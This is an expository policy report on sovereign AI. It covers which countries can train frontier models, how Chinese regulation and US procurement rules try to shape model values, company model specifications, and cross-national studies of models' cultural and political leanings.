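# National control over frontier AI: what the capacity to train frontier models gives a country

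## The claim, and which countries can train frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The best-known families are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. Companies in the United States and China make almost all frontier models, and people elsewhere use them over the internet or download those whose makers allow it. Many governments see this as a weakness. Their usual response is sovereign AI, a policy of bringing some or all of the means of making and running AI under national control. In January 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, knew of one government-backed project of this kind. By mid-2026, there were 184 in 67 countries, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026).

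Most of these projects build data centres or adapt existing models. Some politicians and analysts go further and say that a country should be able to train frontier models itself, because the capacity brings control. They argue that a country that trains frontier models has legal authority over the companies that make them, and that this authority gives it influence over the values the models express, the uses the companies permit and the care they take over safety. They also argue that its officials learn what a new model can do before anyone abroad does, so the country has longer to prepare.

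Each link can fail while the others hold. A laboratory may work in one country and answer to an owner in another. A government may have full authority over a developer but only crude ways to use it. When the US government barred Anthropic in June 2026 from serving foreigners without a licence, the order changed who could use the company's best models but not the models' values. The link from training to early knowledge is weaker still, because a company can keep its findings to itself or share them abroad. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, recounted in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (2026) that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, examined Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, in April 2026 and confirmed that it could find unknown software vulnerabilities.

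### How a frontier model is made

The work falls into five stages, and at each of them somebody makes a choice that a government might like to influence.

In pre-training, the first stage, the developer gathers an enormous body of text, code and images and trains a neural network to predict what comes next in it. Each wrong guess leads to a small adjustment of the network's parameters, or weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Where companies disclose the figures, leading models have trained on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) for more than 100 days, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The research group Epoch AI estimates, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), that most of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in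 2024 went into experiments rather than final training runs. At this stage the developer chooses what data to include and what to leave out. An official might want more text in the national language, or no laboratory protocols for dangerous viruses.

A pre-trained model can continue almost any text but has no consistent manner until it goes through post-training. At this stage, staff write or select examples of good answers, people or other models grade the model's attempts, and further training makes the better-graded behaviour more likely. Some developers also publish a model specification, which describes how the model should behave. During post-training, the developer decides what the model refuses, how it treats a disputed border or a religious question, and whose instructions it puts first. A government that cares about the model's values has the most to gain at this stage.

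The developer tests the model during and after training to measure what it can do, including dangerous things such as breaking into a computer network. Somebody has to decide which dangers to look for, whether outsiders may see the model before the public does, and what result would be bad enough to stop a release.

When releasing a model, a developer can publish the weights or keep them and sell access. Publishing the weights lets anyone with suitable hardware run and alter the model, and it is hard to undo because nobody can recall copies that other people have saved. Of the 95 notable models of 2025 that Stanford HAI classified, developers released 45 through a programming interface, which lets customers' software send requests to the developer's model. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95.

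The fifth stage, service, lasts as long as the model has users. A closed model runs in data centres that its developer owns or rents, and every request passes through them. The developer writes a usage policy (rules on what customers may use the model for), watches for abuse, closes accounts, and can change or withdraw the model overnight. The US government's order of June 2026 took effect at this stage, months after training had ended.

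A country that downloads an open-weight model and trains it further starts at post-training and inherits the choices the original developer made before that stage.

### Four positions a country can hold

Politicians speak of countries "having" AI, which can mean very different things. One is legal authority over the developer, as the United States has over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and China has over Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. A government with this authority can license or inspect the developer, and forbid or compel its actions, within the limits of its own law.

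Britain's situation is different because it hosts the staff of a frontier laboratory. Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, has its headquarters in London, but Google bought it in 2014 and runs it as part of an American group. British law governs the London office as it governs any employer, so Parliament has some power over it. The parent company, however, owns the chips, sells the product and answers to the American government. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 DeepMind used computing power equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that serves as a common unit, all of it within Google's fleet. Stanford HAI counts DeepMind's models under Google, which it credits with twelve notable models in 2025, while it credits Britain with one. The staff do bring know-how that can spread. David Silver, one of DeepMind's architects, has founded a new company in Britain, Ineffable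 Intelligence, and the British government took a stake in it in April 2026. That may matter in ten years, but it gives ministers no say over what Gemini refuses today.

A country may host data centres that belong to a company headquartered elsewhere, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* documentation notes. The host can tax them, ration their electricity and, in an extreme case, seize them, but it cannot make them serve a model that the developer has withdrawn. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how businesses that bought Anthropic's models through the big cloud platforms lost them in June 2026 at the same time as everyone else, because the legal duty fell on the model's supplier. A domestic data centre would have stayed in operation but could not have run any of Anthropic's top models.

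Other countries only use the models. Only 32 countries host data centres built for AI, according to *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Tony Blair Institute, the former British prime minister's think tank. Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, call every country except the United States and China a "dependent state", to varying degrees, which includes Britain despite its researchers.

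### Who has the capacity now

The most commonly quoted estimate is that ninety per cent of the computing power for developing and running frontier AI is in the United States and China. This figure appears in CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the online index behind the project count above. Woodward and Rogoyski repeat it from CNAS, and the Tony Blair Institute's paper gives much the same number. All three seem to rely on a single dataset of AI supercomputers, which *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes. The dataset is now well over a year old, and total capacity in the field has more than tripled each year.

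Epoch AI has since counted in other ways. Its *Geopolitics of AI* page has an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records, of where the chips have ended up. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* covers who bought them, and a companion analysis adds up the holdings of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of AI supercomputers in the 2025 dataset | about 75% | 15% |
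| Location of AI computing power acquired since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
| Ownership at the end of 2025 | 71% (the five companies alone) | just over 5% |

By location, the two countries together now have about 82 per cent. This estimate and the earlier one of 90 per cent count different things, so the drop does not show that capacity is spreading around the world. The inequality between the two countries is a firmer finding. The American share is about seven times the Chinese one by location, and the gap by ownership is wider. The ownership figure leaves out chips smuggled into China in breach of American export controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that these make up roughly a third of China's computing power, and including them would raise its share from 5 per cent to perhaps 7 or 8. Europe has less than 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to a report that Jim Hagemann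 Snabe, the European Commission's envoy for industrial AI, presented in November 2026. Fakti.bg summarised the report in *EU Has 18 Months to Catch Up with the US and China*.

The count of models needs a similar correction. Woodward and Rogoyski, citing the CNAS index, write that all fifty top-ranked models come from the two countries. CNAS updated the index in August 2026, and the text now reads "virtually all", based on LMArena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. So there are exceptions, but too few to change the overall conclusion.

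Other countries do better in broader counts. Stanford HAI lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong. But Epoch AI, which defines the label, calls a model notable if it advanced the state of the art, was historically important or drew many citations, so a notable model can be far from the frontier. A South Korean consortium led by SK Telecom trained a model with 519 billion parameters from scratch, for which CNAS records at most 1,536 Nvidia chips and about 73 days of pre-training. By comparison, Anthropic had the use of about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. CNAS finds that every national model trained from scratch lags far behind the frontier. About two thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has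 2.8 trillion.

Whether China is at the frontier depends on how strictly the frontier is defined. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports rankings in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent in March 2026. A month later, Kyle Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives that China was several months or more behind. Both can be true, because a few months of progress can be a small difference in score. For a government deciding which country to depend on, the practical position is that the United States leads, China follows closely with far less hardware, and no other country is competing with them.

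### What ministers and analysts conclude

Kendall made the British version of the case in a speech in London in April 2026. She argued that countries will either shape AI according to their own interests and values or find themselves at its mercy, and that Britain should be an "AI maker not just an AI taker". Her proposals were milder than that warning and included no plan to train a frontier model. She defined sovereignty as fewer excessive dependencies and more leverage, which Britain would gain by becoming indispensable in parts of the supply chain, and she offered £500 million for British AI companies along with support for chip design.

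Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, gave the argument more weight in November 2026 than she had in September. On 16 September, Soares and Jahangir (2026) report in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means*, she told the European Parliament that Europe could draw the greatest value from frontier technology without developing it. On 30 November, according to Yeni Şafak, she said that a Europe reliant on foreign AI would find its progress "at the mercy of others", and that Europe needed to build frontier models faster. The two positions are compatible, since a country may profit most from using AI and still be exposed if the supply stops. Events may partly explain the change in emphasis. TRT Haber's *AB hızla sanayide yapay zekayı kullanmayı planlıyor* reports that she cited both the American restriction of June and a Chinese proposal, made in October, to put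 export controls on model weights. The Chinese proposal made the obvious alternative to American models look uncertain too.

The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, had already warned in August that whoever controls the most powerful models holds a "kill switch", according to The National (2026). Like von der Leyen, he fears losing access. This worry is narrower than the full chain of claims, which also includes gaining a say over values and safety. A country could in principle secure access without training any models itself.

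In *The Moonshot*, the AI policy analyst Anton Leicht (2026) makes a conditional argument for a country owning a frontier system. If the best systems give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage, and no ally can rely on American permission to use them, then a country without its own system is at the mercy of those who have one, and it should pay for its own whatever the cost. Leicht counts himself among the sceptics and lists ways the premises could be false: models slightly behind the best may be good enough, Washington may be willing to negotiate, or a different technical approach may let latecomers catch up. But he thinks the evidence of 2026 has been moving towards the premises being true, and he says nobody contests the logic. The argument also requires that the attempt could succeed against American pressure, and Leicht himself thinks no middle power could manage it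 alone.

In the Tony Blair Institute's paper, Song and colleagues warn of the opposite danger. They argue that a country that avoids the best foreign systems to stay independent will lose more sovereignty than one that uses them, because its economy, public services and defences will fall behind. They therefore want governments to secure access to frontier models, spread their use, and keep enough domestic computing power for critical services. They call copying frontier-scale capability "neither feasible nor necessary" for most countries. Their advice to secure access was easier to give in January 2026, when they published the paper, than after the American order showed five months later how quickly access could end.

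Woodward and Rogoyski, writing after the order, still favour access, but with more safeguards. They recommend negotiated guarantees, domestic data centres running models that no foreign government can switch off, capacity shared by several countries, and people able to test and operate the systems. Their own historical example weakens the case for negotiated guarantees. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the power to deny it in a crisis. Europe paid for its own satellite system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance, because such assurances are never fully credible. They think building frontier models year after year is much harder than launching satellites, so most states will have to accept the doubt and keep a weaker system in reserve. They concede that this reserve is "a floor, not parity", because it would handle much routine cyber defence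 but leave a country behind an attacker who has the best model.

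## Who decides what a model values

People say a model has values when it behaves in a consistent way, such as refusing certain requests or treating a disputed island as belonging to one country. This behavior results from choices that a developer's staff make over many months, so a government that wants a say in a model's values has to influence those choices. China's government does this through legal requirements. The American government has authority over more of the leading developers than any other government, but it has mostly tried to influence values as a customer.

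### Where values enter

The developer first chooses what text to train on. If most of it comes from American websites, it will contain far more American arguments about guns or free speech than Indonesian ones, and the model's answers will tend to reflect that. The developer's staff pick the sources and filters and rarely publish either. A government can ban certain kinds of material from the training data, but it cannot check whether the developer has complied unless it has a right of inspection or the company cooperates.

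Post-training gives finer control. If the graders keep marking down answers that take sides on abortion, the model learns not to take sides. The company decides who grades and by what standard, although a government can set a test that the finished model has to pass.

One use of a model specification is to give graders a standard to grade against. The developer writes the specification and can change it at any time. A government could demand to see it or, if its law allowed, dictate parts of it.

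After a model's release, companies can still change the values it expresses. The developer, or a business that builds a product on the model, can put standing instructions ahead of every conversation (a system prompt) and run filters that block certain questions or answers. Companies can change both within hours. Any government that controls access to a large market can press for such changes, even if it has no frontier laboratory, so a home government has its smallest advantage at this stage. Filters only hide answers, so the model's earlier behavior returns if the company removes them.

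### China: values by regulation

China's requirements begin with the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the internet regulator and six other agencies issued in July 2023. Article 4 requires providers to uphold the "core socialist values", a Communist Party list of twelve that includes prosperity, democracy, patriotism and friendship. It also bans certain content, including incitement to overturn the socialist system and anything that harms the nation's image. The Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a company or university that develops a model without offering it to that public.

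The Measures regulate how companies make a model as well as which answers they must keep from users. Under Article 7, providers must use lawful training data and work to improve its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity. Article 8 requires clear rules for the people who label data by hand. Under Article 14, a provider that finds its model has produced illegal content must stop the output, correct the model through measures such as further training, and report to the authorities. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from and how staff labelled it.

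The detailed rules are in a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025. Before a company collects data from a source, such as a website, a supplier or a public dataset, it must check a random sample. If more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not collect from that source. After collection, it must sample the data again, with the same limit, and then filter everything that is left. An annex lists 29 kinds of illegal and unhealthy content. The first eight define a breach of the core socialist values, and they include separatism and harm to the national image as well as terrorism and pornography. A foreign newspaper with enough critical reporting on Tibet could therefore fail the check, and the developer would then be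 unable to collect its science and sports pages either.

The same list governs post-training. Companies must train and test the annotators who label data, and at least one reviewer must approve every label meant to make the model safer. The annotators work from the annex, so "safer" includes politically safer.

Then the company tests the model. The suggested method uses a bank of at least 2,000 questions, refreshed every month, that covers all 29 risks and two more for specialised services. At least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be free of these risks. The standard applies this threshold to the model's own output, before any other processing, so a company whose model fails has to change the model rather than add a strict filter.

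Another set of at least 500 questions tests whether the model refuses what it should, and a further 500 test whether it refuses too much. The second set must include questions on China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", which discourages the easiest solution, a model that refuses all political questions. The developer needs a model that discusses the Chinese state within the permitted limits.

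Article 17 of the Measures also requires providers whose services could sway public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. In practice this covers any large public chatbot, and companies go through the process before launch. The standard, GB/T 45654, is recommended rather than mandatory, as the "T" indicates, but it has more force than that status suggests because it is meant to support the filing.

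It is less certain how tightly these rules constrain companies. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, doubts that officials can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei Cloud also helped draft the standard, according to the Standardization Administration of China, as did a research institute of the police ministry. The annex also leaves out much of a model's character. Companies still largely decide how warm a model is, how readily it disagrees with a user and how cautious it is about medical advice.

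Chinese regulators are becoming more prescriptive about training data. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, asked for comments on draft rules for chatbots that imitate human company. Under the draft, according to gmt8press (2025), providers should train on datasets that conform to the core socialist values and embody traditional Chinese culture. The 2025 standard had mainly covered what developers should remove from their data, but the draft also covered what they should include.

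### The United States: values by purchase

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It sets conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy, but does not regulate what a model tells a private user. This may be close to the limit of what a president can do alone, because American law strongly protects private speech and the courts have not settled how far that protection extends to a chatbot's answers.

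The order has two principles. In December, White House budget director Russell Vought told agencies how to apply them (Vought, 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*). "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" means it does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user has asked for them or can readily see them. On a plain reading, a vendor with a slanted system prompt could therefore comply by showing it to the user.

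Vought mostly asks vendors for documents. They must provide their usage policy, a model card (a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores) and user guides, and they must give users a way to complain about biased answers. For more sensitive uses, the agency can ask how training affected factual accuracy, what the system prompt contains, what the filters block and how the model performed on bias tests. It can also ask whether the developer altered the model to satisfy a foreign government. Agencies should avoid demanding the model's weights. If a vendor refuses to correct a problem, the agency can end the contract.

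None of this lets an official choose training data or write any part of a model specification. The guidance exempts national security systems, although Vought encourages agencies to apply it there where practicable. Agencies need only run ordinary checks on models under free open-source licences. The guidance lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

Officials have also had trouble saying what the neutrality rule forbids. The order gave "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) as its example of a dogma, according to Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026). Vought's version of the principle left the example out. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, put it back in a draft contract clause in March 2026, according to JD Supra's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI*.

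A June revision of the GSA's draft AI clause drew more than 75 comments over the summer. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the critics. CGP, a contractors' association, objected in *GSA AI Terms and Conditions Comments* (2026) that most government contractors only use another company's model or build it into a larger product, so they cannot guarantee its neutrality. An agency can press the firm that signs the contract, but that firm often did not train the model.

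The GSA then retreated in its final clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the clause drops the ban on embedding partisan judgements and most references to "unbiased AI principles". Vendors must now make "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model for accuracy and objectivity. The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. Vendors must also disclose whether anyone changed the model to meet a foreign government's request or rules, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*.

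Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer at George Washington University, told Will (*‘Hallelujah’*, 2026) that the changes showed how unworkable the original requirement had been. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thought an official could still use the loose wording to coerce a vendor, though with less leeway than under the earlier drafts.

The Pentagon took the opposite approach in the same week. In a memo of 20 October, it called compliance with the order and Vought's guidance mandatory and supplied contract templates. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, contractors get 15 business days to answer a written notice that a model's output seems to break the rules, though each part of the department may adapt the contract wording to its own purchases. The order still stands in December 2026, but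 two of the government's largest buyers differ in how strictly they apply it.

It is harder to establish whether any of this has changed a model. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, wrote in March that the administration had penalised nobody. She pointed out that vendors assess their own models, and that Vought told agencies to amend existing contracts only where practicable. Her organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had joined others in complaining about xAI's Grok, which had produced claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and Holocaust-denial talking points. Agencies went on using Grok, including on a Pentagon platform open to three million people. Hickok campaigns for tougher rules and is not neutral, but if the government would not act on a complaint like that one, vendors had little reason to fear it would act on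 subtler problems.

The contracts are also too small to give agencies much leverage. Hickok reports that xAI was supplying Grok for 42 cents per agency and that OpenAI had a contract for one dollar. A company might still care about larger contracts that could follow. OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of their models' political bias in the autumn of 2025, a few months after the order. The timing is consistent with the order having had some effect, but it doesn't show that the order prompted the tests, let alone that either company trained its models differently. The administration has pushed much harder over military use, but that dispute is about what customers may do with a model.

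### What the companies write for themselves

The American government plays only a marginal role in deciding what American models are supposed to value, so developers settle most of it in their own documents. OpenAI first published its document, the Model Spec, in 2024. On 29 October 2026, it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and it requires the model to work out what people want and use judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation, rather than obey them literally.

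The document also sets an order of authority, described in Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). OpenAI writes the text and sets the outer limits, businesses that build on the model direct it within those limits, and users direct it within what OpenAI and those businesses allow. A government has no rank of its own and is treated as another customer. OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed guidance on style, reasoning that a model's manner should suit each user's language, culture and preferences.

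It kept a firmer rule that the model should approach questions objectively. Users and developers can ask for a particular point of view, but the model should not adopt one by guessing what the user would like to hear. This is close to the neutrality principle in Trump's order, which also makes an exception for judgements the user asks for. A company selling to people of all political views has commercial reasons to adopt the same rule, so the resemblance is weak evidence of government influence.

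Anthropic's equivalent is the constitution for its Claude models, and it published a long new version in January 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) contrasts the rules in OpenAI's document with the constitution's stress on character and virtue. Anthropic explains its reasons at length, keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions and otherwise asks the model to weigh competing considerations. OpenAI seems to have moved a little in that direction, since it is now exploring how to train models to understand its principles. But Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, finds the new Spec much like the old one in philosophy and in practice.

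The difference between a rule and a disposition matters to any government that wants to help draft a model's values. Officials can read a rule, object to it and test whether the model follows it. They would find it much harder to regulate a disposition to be wise, and even harder to show in court that a developer had failed to instil one.

No government has a formal role in writing OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution, though members of the public have had a small one. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world on how its models should behave and compared their views with the Spec. Respondents largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI adopted some changes where they did not. OpenAI also invites comments on each version. In 2023, Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans help draft principles for an experimental model, and it consulted outside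 specialists on the 2026 constitution. Most industries do less to consult the public and outside experts, but each company chose the questions and decided which answers to act on.

Writing the document does not give a company full control either. When OpenAI tested its models against the Spec, GPT-4o complied 72 per cent of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89 per cent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 per cent. Some of the gain over GPT-4o reflects changes to the Spec since OpenAI trained the older models, though the company thinks much of the improvement is real. Chinese regulators, who prohibit quite different content, also accepted a compliance rate of about 90 per cent. A government that could dictate every word of a specification would still get a model that departs from it fairly often.

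### A country's influence and its government's

*Cultural (In)Competence* (Spliethöver, Lötfering and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well models recognise stereotypes from different countries, reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek filtered out training data reflecting US-specific views for its 2024 model, DeepSeek-V2, and that the model then did worse on tests of alignment with American views. DeepSeek's technical report described the filter more broadly, as removing contentious material shaped by regional cultures. Under either description, a team in China decided which moral views the model should learn less about, and the effect was measurable.

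It is much less clear from the filter alone whether government rules led DeepSeek to make this decision. The 2023 Measures were already in force, and such a filter would have helped the company comply. But its engineers may equally have thought it odd to teach American moral judgements to a model for Chinese users, and might have done the same in a country with no such rules.

Sometimes nobody decides what a model values. In 2023 Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, released a trial version of a model designed to handle traditional Chinese text better. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) recounts that when a user asked about National Day, the model gave China's date, 1 October. The developers blamed unexpected uses and the model's tendency to invent things, and Chavez thinks training data from China probably made the problem worse. Beijing had no authority over the academy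 and gave it no instructions, but far more Chinese text comes from the mainland than from Taiwan.

American influence works in much the same way. The Singapore team behind SEA-LION, a family of models for South-East Asian languages, worried about a "West Coast American bias" in American models. That phrase is more precise than "American values". Engineers in San Francisco write the specifications and much of the training text is American, so the models very likely lean towards the views of educated Californians. Whether measurements show this lean is a separate question, but the federal government plainly believes they do. In Trump's order, the most powerful home government in the world is in effect complaining that models made under its authority express values it dislikes.

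A model can therefore reflect the country where it was made even if the government had no say in its values. This influence comes from the developers and their data, so a country that trained a frontier model would probably get some of it without government action. British staff drawing on British law and literature might well produce a model that sounded less Californian. To have a say, ministers would need either a law that governs training, as China's does, or enough purchasing power to influence a developer. Few democracies would want to pass such a law, and the American experience with purchasing power has been discouraging, even though the US government is the largest customer.

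In both countries, the public has less say than the government over what models value. Chinese regulators invited comments on their draft rules for human-like chatbots, and OpenAI consulted its thousand respondents, but neither had to act on the replies. The GSA did change its clause after consultation. The respondents, who included some of the largest US technology companies, mainly asked the government to make fewer demands about models' values.

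## Whether models carry their country's values

The case for training a model at home depends on two assumptions. The first is that a model takes on the outlook of the country where its developers work, and the second is that such a model suits people there better than a foreign one does. Either can hold without the other. A Korean model may differ from an American one and still suit Koreans badly, and an American model may suit them well because it was trained on a lot of Korean text. Researchers have tested both assumptions since 2024, mostly by asking models from several countries the same questions and comparing their answers with each other or with people's answers.

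### Differences by country of origin

Asking a model directly for its political opinions gives unstable results, because a small change in wording can change the answer. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) instead asked 19 models to describe each of 3,991 politically relevant people from recent history. In a new conversation, they showed the model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. They did this in whichever of the six official UN languages a model supported.

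The team also labelled these people with 61 tags, such as support for the European Union, and averaged each model's ratings by tag. A single line from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism accounted for 54.7 per cent of the variation in these averages. Answers in English, French and Spanish fell towards the progressive end, and answers in Arabic, Chinese and Russian towards the conservative end. Ratings also varied with the developer's region. Western models were relatively favourable to people associated with equality, minority groups and human rights, and Chinese models were especially hard on critics of China. Models from Arab countries stood furthest from the rest, though there were only two of them.

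The sharpest contrast was between Chinese models questioned in Chinese and American models questioned in English. The American group was much warmer towards Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese group was warmer towards Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. This comparison varies both the models' origin and the language, so it shows what typical users in the two countries would read, but not how much of the difference comes from the developer. Having each model grade its own text is also somewhat circular, since what a model rates as neutral may depend on where it was made.

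Models from the same country also differed. Among the American models, Google's Gemini was the most favourable to progressive figures, and xAI's Grok, at the other end of the range, favoured advocates of national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were closer to Grok, and Meta's to Gemini. Among the Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen favoured people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's favoured economic strategy and central planning. Buyl and colleagues suggest that this is because Baidu builds for the Chinese market and Alibaba for an international one. If so, a country that trains its own model gets one that reflects the outlook of the company that built it and the customers it serves, which may differ from the outlook the government wanted.

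*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026) examined social questions rather than political figures. It asked two American models (GPT-4.1 and Llama 3) and two Chinese ones (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5) whether they agreed with 281 statements from Kialo, a debating website. It scored the replies on six dimensions that the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede developed to compare national cultures: acceptance of hierarchy, individualism, drive for achievement, avoidance of uncertainty, long-term thinking and indulgence. For example, the American models generally agreed that "Unpaid internships should be banned", which lowers the score for acceptance of hierarchy, while the Chinese models tended to disagree.

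On all six dimensions, the American and Chinese models differed in broadly the same direction as Americans and Chinese do in surveys. But that comparison used only the statements on which the two groups of models had disagreed. Selecting those statements guaranteed a gap but not its direction, so the match with the surveys is still some evidence that models carry their country's values. When all the relevant statements were included and each model was questioned in its home language, the American and Chinese averages differed by at most 0.23 on a scale from −2 to +2. On every dimension, the two American models differed from each other by more than the national averages did. For long-term thinking, GPT-4.1 scored 0.18 and Llama 1.09, and both Chinese models fell between them.

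Switching between English and Chinese changed the scores less than Buyl and colleagues' results suggest. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek each shifted significantly on two of the six dimensions, and most other differences were not statistically significant. Negru and colleagues take this as a sign that models apply the same profile to everyone. The lack of significant differences may partly reflect too little data, since only 24 statements concerned long-term thinking. The Chinese versions also came from Google Translate, and no Chinese speaker checked them.

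DeepSeek fits the national pattern poorly. In Negru and colleagues' scores, it was about as averse to hierarchy as the American models and the most indulgent of the four. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, found something similar with the questionnaire that Hofstede's method uses on people. They gave its 24 questions to eight models, 50 times each, and added up each model's distance from each country's survey scores across the six dimensions. DeepSeek-V3.1 came closest to the United States, at 52 points in total, or about nine per dimension, while OpenAI's GPT-5 was 87 points away. The DeepSeek models were also the furthest from China's scores, by an average of more than 40 points per dimension. The filter DeepSeek applied to US-specific views in 2024 evidently did not determine the values of its later models.

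Luther and Brown conclude that a model's values come from its training data and not from its country of origin. Their results raise doubts about the questionnaire, however, because Llama 3.1 and GPT-4, both American, came out closest to Iran. Nothing obvious about how Meta and OpenAI work would explain this. A more likely explanation is that a survey about bosses, job security and free time measures little in a system that has none of them.

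The three studies are easier to reconcile if a country influences its models most on politically sensitive subjects. The clearest Chinese pattern is in how models treat dissidents and party leaders, and Chinese law regulates what models may say about them. No regulation specifies how indulgent a chatbot should be, and in that respect DeepSeek resembles American models. None of the teams tested this explanation, and Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify causes because most developers disclose too little about how they build their models.

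### How well a home model fits its own people

Buyl and colleagues suggest that their results may persuade governments to encourage home-grown models that reflect local views. That would make sense only if home-grown models did reflect them. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) at Seoul National University tested whether they do in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*. They gave ten models multiple-choice questions in six languages, with between 100 and 227 questions per language, drawn from sources such as citizenship tests and school and civil service exams. One Korean question asks which of four festivals was not a main holiday of the Joseon dynasty.

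| Language of the questions | Home or regional model | Its score | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Qwen2-72B (Alibaba) | 85.3% | 81.7% |
| French | Mistral-123B (Mistral AI) | 95.2% | 98.1% |
| Korean | HyperClovaX (Naver) | 71.7% | 87.6% |
| Thai | Typhoon-Llama3-8B (SCBX) | 45.8% | 72.7% |
| Norwegian | Nordic-Llama3-8B (AI Sweden) | 61.4% | 95.1% |

OpenAI's GPT-4o beat the home model everywhere except in China. Size explains part of this, because the Thai and Nordic models have only about 8 billion parameters and GPT-4o is far larger. Among the bigger models, Korea's HyperClovaX did better than the table suggests. It scored 14 points more on the Korean questions than Mistral-123B and 16 more than Qwen2-72B, so Naver's work on Korean helped, though not enough to match the frontier model of the day.

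The Thai and Nordic models allow a cleaner comparison, because their developers started from Meta's Llama 3 and trained it further on local text. The original Llama scored 47.1 per cent on the Thai questions and 62.4 per cent on the Norwegian ones, in each case about a point more than the adapted version. The extra training therefore brought no measurable gain on the subjects it was meant to help with.

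Exams test knowledge more than values. A model can know every Joseon holiday without sharing a Korean view of what children owe their parents. When Taiwan's trial model gave the mainland's National Day, that was also primarily a factual error. Chae and colleagues tried to measure values more directly by asking 15 native speakers to rate answers about etiquette, taboos and family life, without telling them which model wrote each answer. On a five-point scale of cultural fit, GPT-4o scored 4.8 in Korean and HyperClovaX 4.3. In Norwegian, GPT-4o scored 5.0 and the Nordic model 1.8. HyperClovaX scored higher than GPT-4o, 4.7 to 4.3, when the models had to continue a passage from a Korean novel. The raters of American English gave the top mark for cultural fit to a small French model. With only 15 raters across six languages, gaps of half a point mean little.

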